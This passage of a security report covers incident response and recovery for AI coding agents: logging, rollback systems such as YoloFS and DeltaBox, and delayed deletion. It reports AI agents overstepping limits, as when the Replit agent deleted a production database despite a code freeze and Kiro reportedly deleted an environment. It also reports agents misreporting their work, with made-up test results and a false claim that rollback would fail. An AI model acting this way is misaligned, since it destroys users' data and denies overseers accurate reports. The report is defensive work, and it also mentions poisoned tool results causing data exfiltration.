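Responders need to know when the session went wrong, what it read and changed, and which credentials it used. They can't rely on the agent to tell them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Where the agent's reaction was known, 68% of the time it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, 21% of the time it recognised the harm and apologised, and 11% of the time it gave a false account, such as made-up test results or recovery steps.

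A log on the example laptop isn't much better evidence if it belongs to the developer's account, because the agent can edit it. The harness or a broker should send each entry to another machine as it happens. Commey's broker, described earlier, writes a signed record of each valid request before carrying it out, so a crash can't leave an effect with no record at all. Each record also includes a fingerprint of the one before it:

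fingerprint of entry *n* = hash(fingerprint of entry *n* − 1, contents of entry *n*)

Changing an old entry changes every fingerprint after it, which makes the alteration detectable. Someone could still cut off the end of the log and leave a shorter chain that looks valid. To detect that, an investigator needs a later fingerprint or receipt kept elsewhere.

Even a complete log of an agent's calls may not reveal what compromised the session. Anthropic warns that when a poisoned tool result leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. Investigators also need the text the agent read, but it may include secrets, so the company has to protect any log that contains it.

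Responders also have to separate the agent's actions from the developer's. Suppose 400 changes were made with the developer's cloud login on the day of the attack. If the agent used the same login, responders have to examine all 400, and undoing them all would destroy the developer's own work. If the agent has its own identity and each session has a number, responders can start with the changes recorded under the compromised session's number. They still have to check the changes made with the developer's login if the session could read its credentials.

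Isolating an agent can make it harder to stop a compromised session and undo its effects. Companies often install endpoint detection software, which watches for suspicious activity on employees' computers. When their security teams evaluated Claude Cowork, they found that this software couldn't see inside the virtual machine that contained Claude. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

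The virtual machine reduces what an attacker can steal but may delay the discovery of a theft. Monitoring the machine's network connections from outside restores some visibility, but it won't show file deletions.

### The Replit database deletion

An agent can do great damage without stealing anything or crossing its boundary. In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, an online software development platform. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent not to proceed without approval.

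The freeze was an instruction to the model, and the agent still had a working connection to the production database. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent admitted running unauthorised commands and wrote that it had panicked at empty query results. A model can generate such an explanation whether or not it is true, so the explanation is weak evidence of the cause.

The agent also told Lemkin, wrongly, that a rollback wouldn't work. Lemkin got the data back. Fortune describes the recovery as manual, while Lemkin wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that "the rollback did work". If he had believed the agent, he might have permanently lost data that was recoverable. A company should therefore write down and test its recovery procedure before it needs it.

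Replit's rollback covers the entire development environment, including database changes and the conversation with the AI, according to a description quoted by The Stack. A rollback that broad is easy to use, but it discards any good work done since the chosen point.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Replit began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation probably matters most, because an agent with no connection to production can't delete production data, however it interprets an instruction.

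### The AWS outage and Kiro

An outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours in December 2025. According to Reuters, the Financial Times linked the outage to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, and reported that engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. The incident affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon also called the newspaper's report of a second AWS outage entirely false. It has since required a colleague's review before anyone gets production access.

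GeekWire noted that the original article had already included the user-error defence, and that Amazon has a reason to resist the story because it sells such agents to customers. Amazon's reply doesn't name Kiro or address the reported decision to delete the environment.

Both explanations could be true. The agent may have chosen a drastic repair, and the misconfigured role may have let it carry it out. Amazon is right that the same role could have led to an outage with any tool or a manual command. But that doesn't mean every tool or engineer with that role would have been equally likely to delete the environment. Peer review of access addresses the role but doesn't change the agent's judgement.

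### Staging changes until someone accepts them

Neither case required a compromised session, and an agent that maintains databases may need permission to change them. A company can still make destructive changes provisional or reversible.

In the collection of reports by Zhong and colleagues, 40% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks with a known outcome were unrecoverable, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to repair. The reports come from people who posted about a problem or security researchers who went looking for one, so the percentages don't measure how often agents destroy files in ordinary use. Losses that took a minute to fix are probably missing.

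The same researchers built YoloFS, a file system for Linux that holds an agent's changes in a staging area. On the example laptop, it would work roughly like this:

1. The agent runs a test command that also deletes a folder of sample data.
2. YoloFS records the deletion in the staging area. The session sees the folder as gone, but the original is intact.
3. It takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command changed.
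4. The agent can return to the earlier snapshot and try another command.
5. At the end, the developer reviews the remaining changes and either commits them to the real files or rejects them.

In tests of YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but they stayed in the staging area, where the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time with or without YoloFS, but needed fewer responses from the user with it.

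With only 11 tasks, the true rate of self-correction could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 94%. That rate also applies only to an agent that tries to correct itself. If a stranger controls the session, the agent has no reason to undo the harm, and the developer's final review has to catch it. A malicious line in a long test file is harder to spot in that review than a missing folder.

### Restoring files and running programs together

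Restoring files doesn't reset the programs that were using them. A program may still refer to a file that no longer exists, or a malicious process may keep running and repeat the damage. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox that saves files and process memory together. The sandbox was built for agents that try many solutions to a problem and back out of the bad ones, not as a defence against attackers.

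DeltaBox is fast because it saves only what changed. On code-repair tasks, an average step changed about 12.2% of process memory and 0.005% of the files. To make a checkpoint, DeltaBox freezes the current layer of files, puts a new writable layer on top, and keeps a frozen copy of the process. To restore a checkpoint, it switches to the old layer and then starts a new process from the frozen copy.

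| System | Time to save a checkpoint | Time to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 839.8 ms | 643.9 ms |
| E2B | 1,072.0 ms | 424.7 ms |

At those speeds, saving a checkpoint before each of 200 commands would take about two seconds in DeltaBox and more than three and a half minutes in E2B, a commercial agent sandbox. DeltaBox saves checkpoints while the agent waits for the model, so they don't delay the agent. If DeltaBox has discarded the frozen process to save memory, restoring it from disk takes 9.29 milliseconds instead.

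Dong and colleagues measured speed and consistency but didn't test recovery from an attack. To recover from one, someone also has to choose a checkpoint from before the takeover. If the agent had read the planted comment before that checkpoint, the restored session may still contain it, and the agent may go wrong again.

### Transactions and delayed deletion

A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. Without one, an agent that fails halfway through renaming a database column and updating the code that uses it could leave the two inconsistent. Rashidi's survey includes a sandbox that wraps an agent's actions in transactions. In its designers' own evaluation, it intercepted every high-risk command and every rollback succeeded. Those results depend on which commands the designers counted as high-risk, and in earlier tests, command lists often omitted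 some that belonged on them.

Delayed deletion is simpler and works for services that a sandbox can't snapshot. When the agent asks a cloud service to delete a database, the service hides it at once but keeps the data for a set period, say seven days. During that time, anyone with the right permission can restore it. The agent's credential must not allow it to shorten this period or purge the hidden data. In the PocketOS incident, a delay outside the agent's control would have left time to recover the production data and its backups.

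The waiting period before a deletion becomes permanent has to be longer than it takes someone to notice the loss, so an archive that people open once a year needs a much longer period than a live customer database. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether and when users noticed the harm, 83% of users noticed immediately, 10% noticed later, and the rest never found out. Delayed deletion takes up storage and can conflict with a legal duty to erase personal data promptly.

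| Method | Who decides what to keep | What it restores | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged changes | The user, before the changes reach the real files | Any staged file | The user may approve a harmful change |
| Snapshots | The agent, the user or a program, afterwards | Files, and in some systems running programs | The snapshot may already contain the compromise |
| Transactions | A program, according to rules set in advance | Everything inside the transaction | Effects outside it remain |
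| Delayed deletion | A person, within the waiting period | Deleted data | It doesn't restore overwritten data unless the service also keeps old versions |

### Effects that no rollback reaches

All four methods work only on systems the company controls. Restoring the laptop to its state at 8:59 wouldn't remove the credentials from the stranger's computer. In the collection by Zhong and colleagues, 17% of the harmful operations were leaks of secrets, and even a file system that could reverse every write and deletion couldn't undo those.

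The company can make a leaked credential useless by revoking it, but it can't revoke a customer's medical history or its own source code. If that kind of data leaks, the company responds by telling the people affected and limiting what others can do with it. Technical controls can protect such data only before it leaks, by keeping it out of the session's reach or stopping the session from sending it out.

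DeltaBox can remove a package that an agent installed in its sandbox, because the package is only files and processes there, but it can't undo anything the package's installation script sent over the network. If the session used the laptop's publishing token to release a tampered package, the company can withdraw the release but can't uninstall it from other people's machines, as was also the case with the Cline release. GitHub's advisory on Trivy warns that malicious copies may also remain in intermediary caches after the maintainers have deleted the originals.

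Deleting a pushed branch from GitHub likewise doesn't remove it from a colleague's laptop or undo what a build job has already done with production secrets. The company has to trace what each copy affected and, if a build job ran, treat that job's credentials as stolen too.

Sometimes a company can't restore even its own systems exactly. After the Trivy attack, GitHub treated the hijacked version tags as permanent, so the maintainers couldn't recreate them under their old names. They published replacements with a "v" at the start of each name, but three replacements were still missing when the advisory was last updated on 30 March. Projects that had used the old names had to edit their build files before they could run the safe code again.
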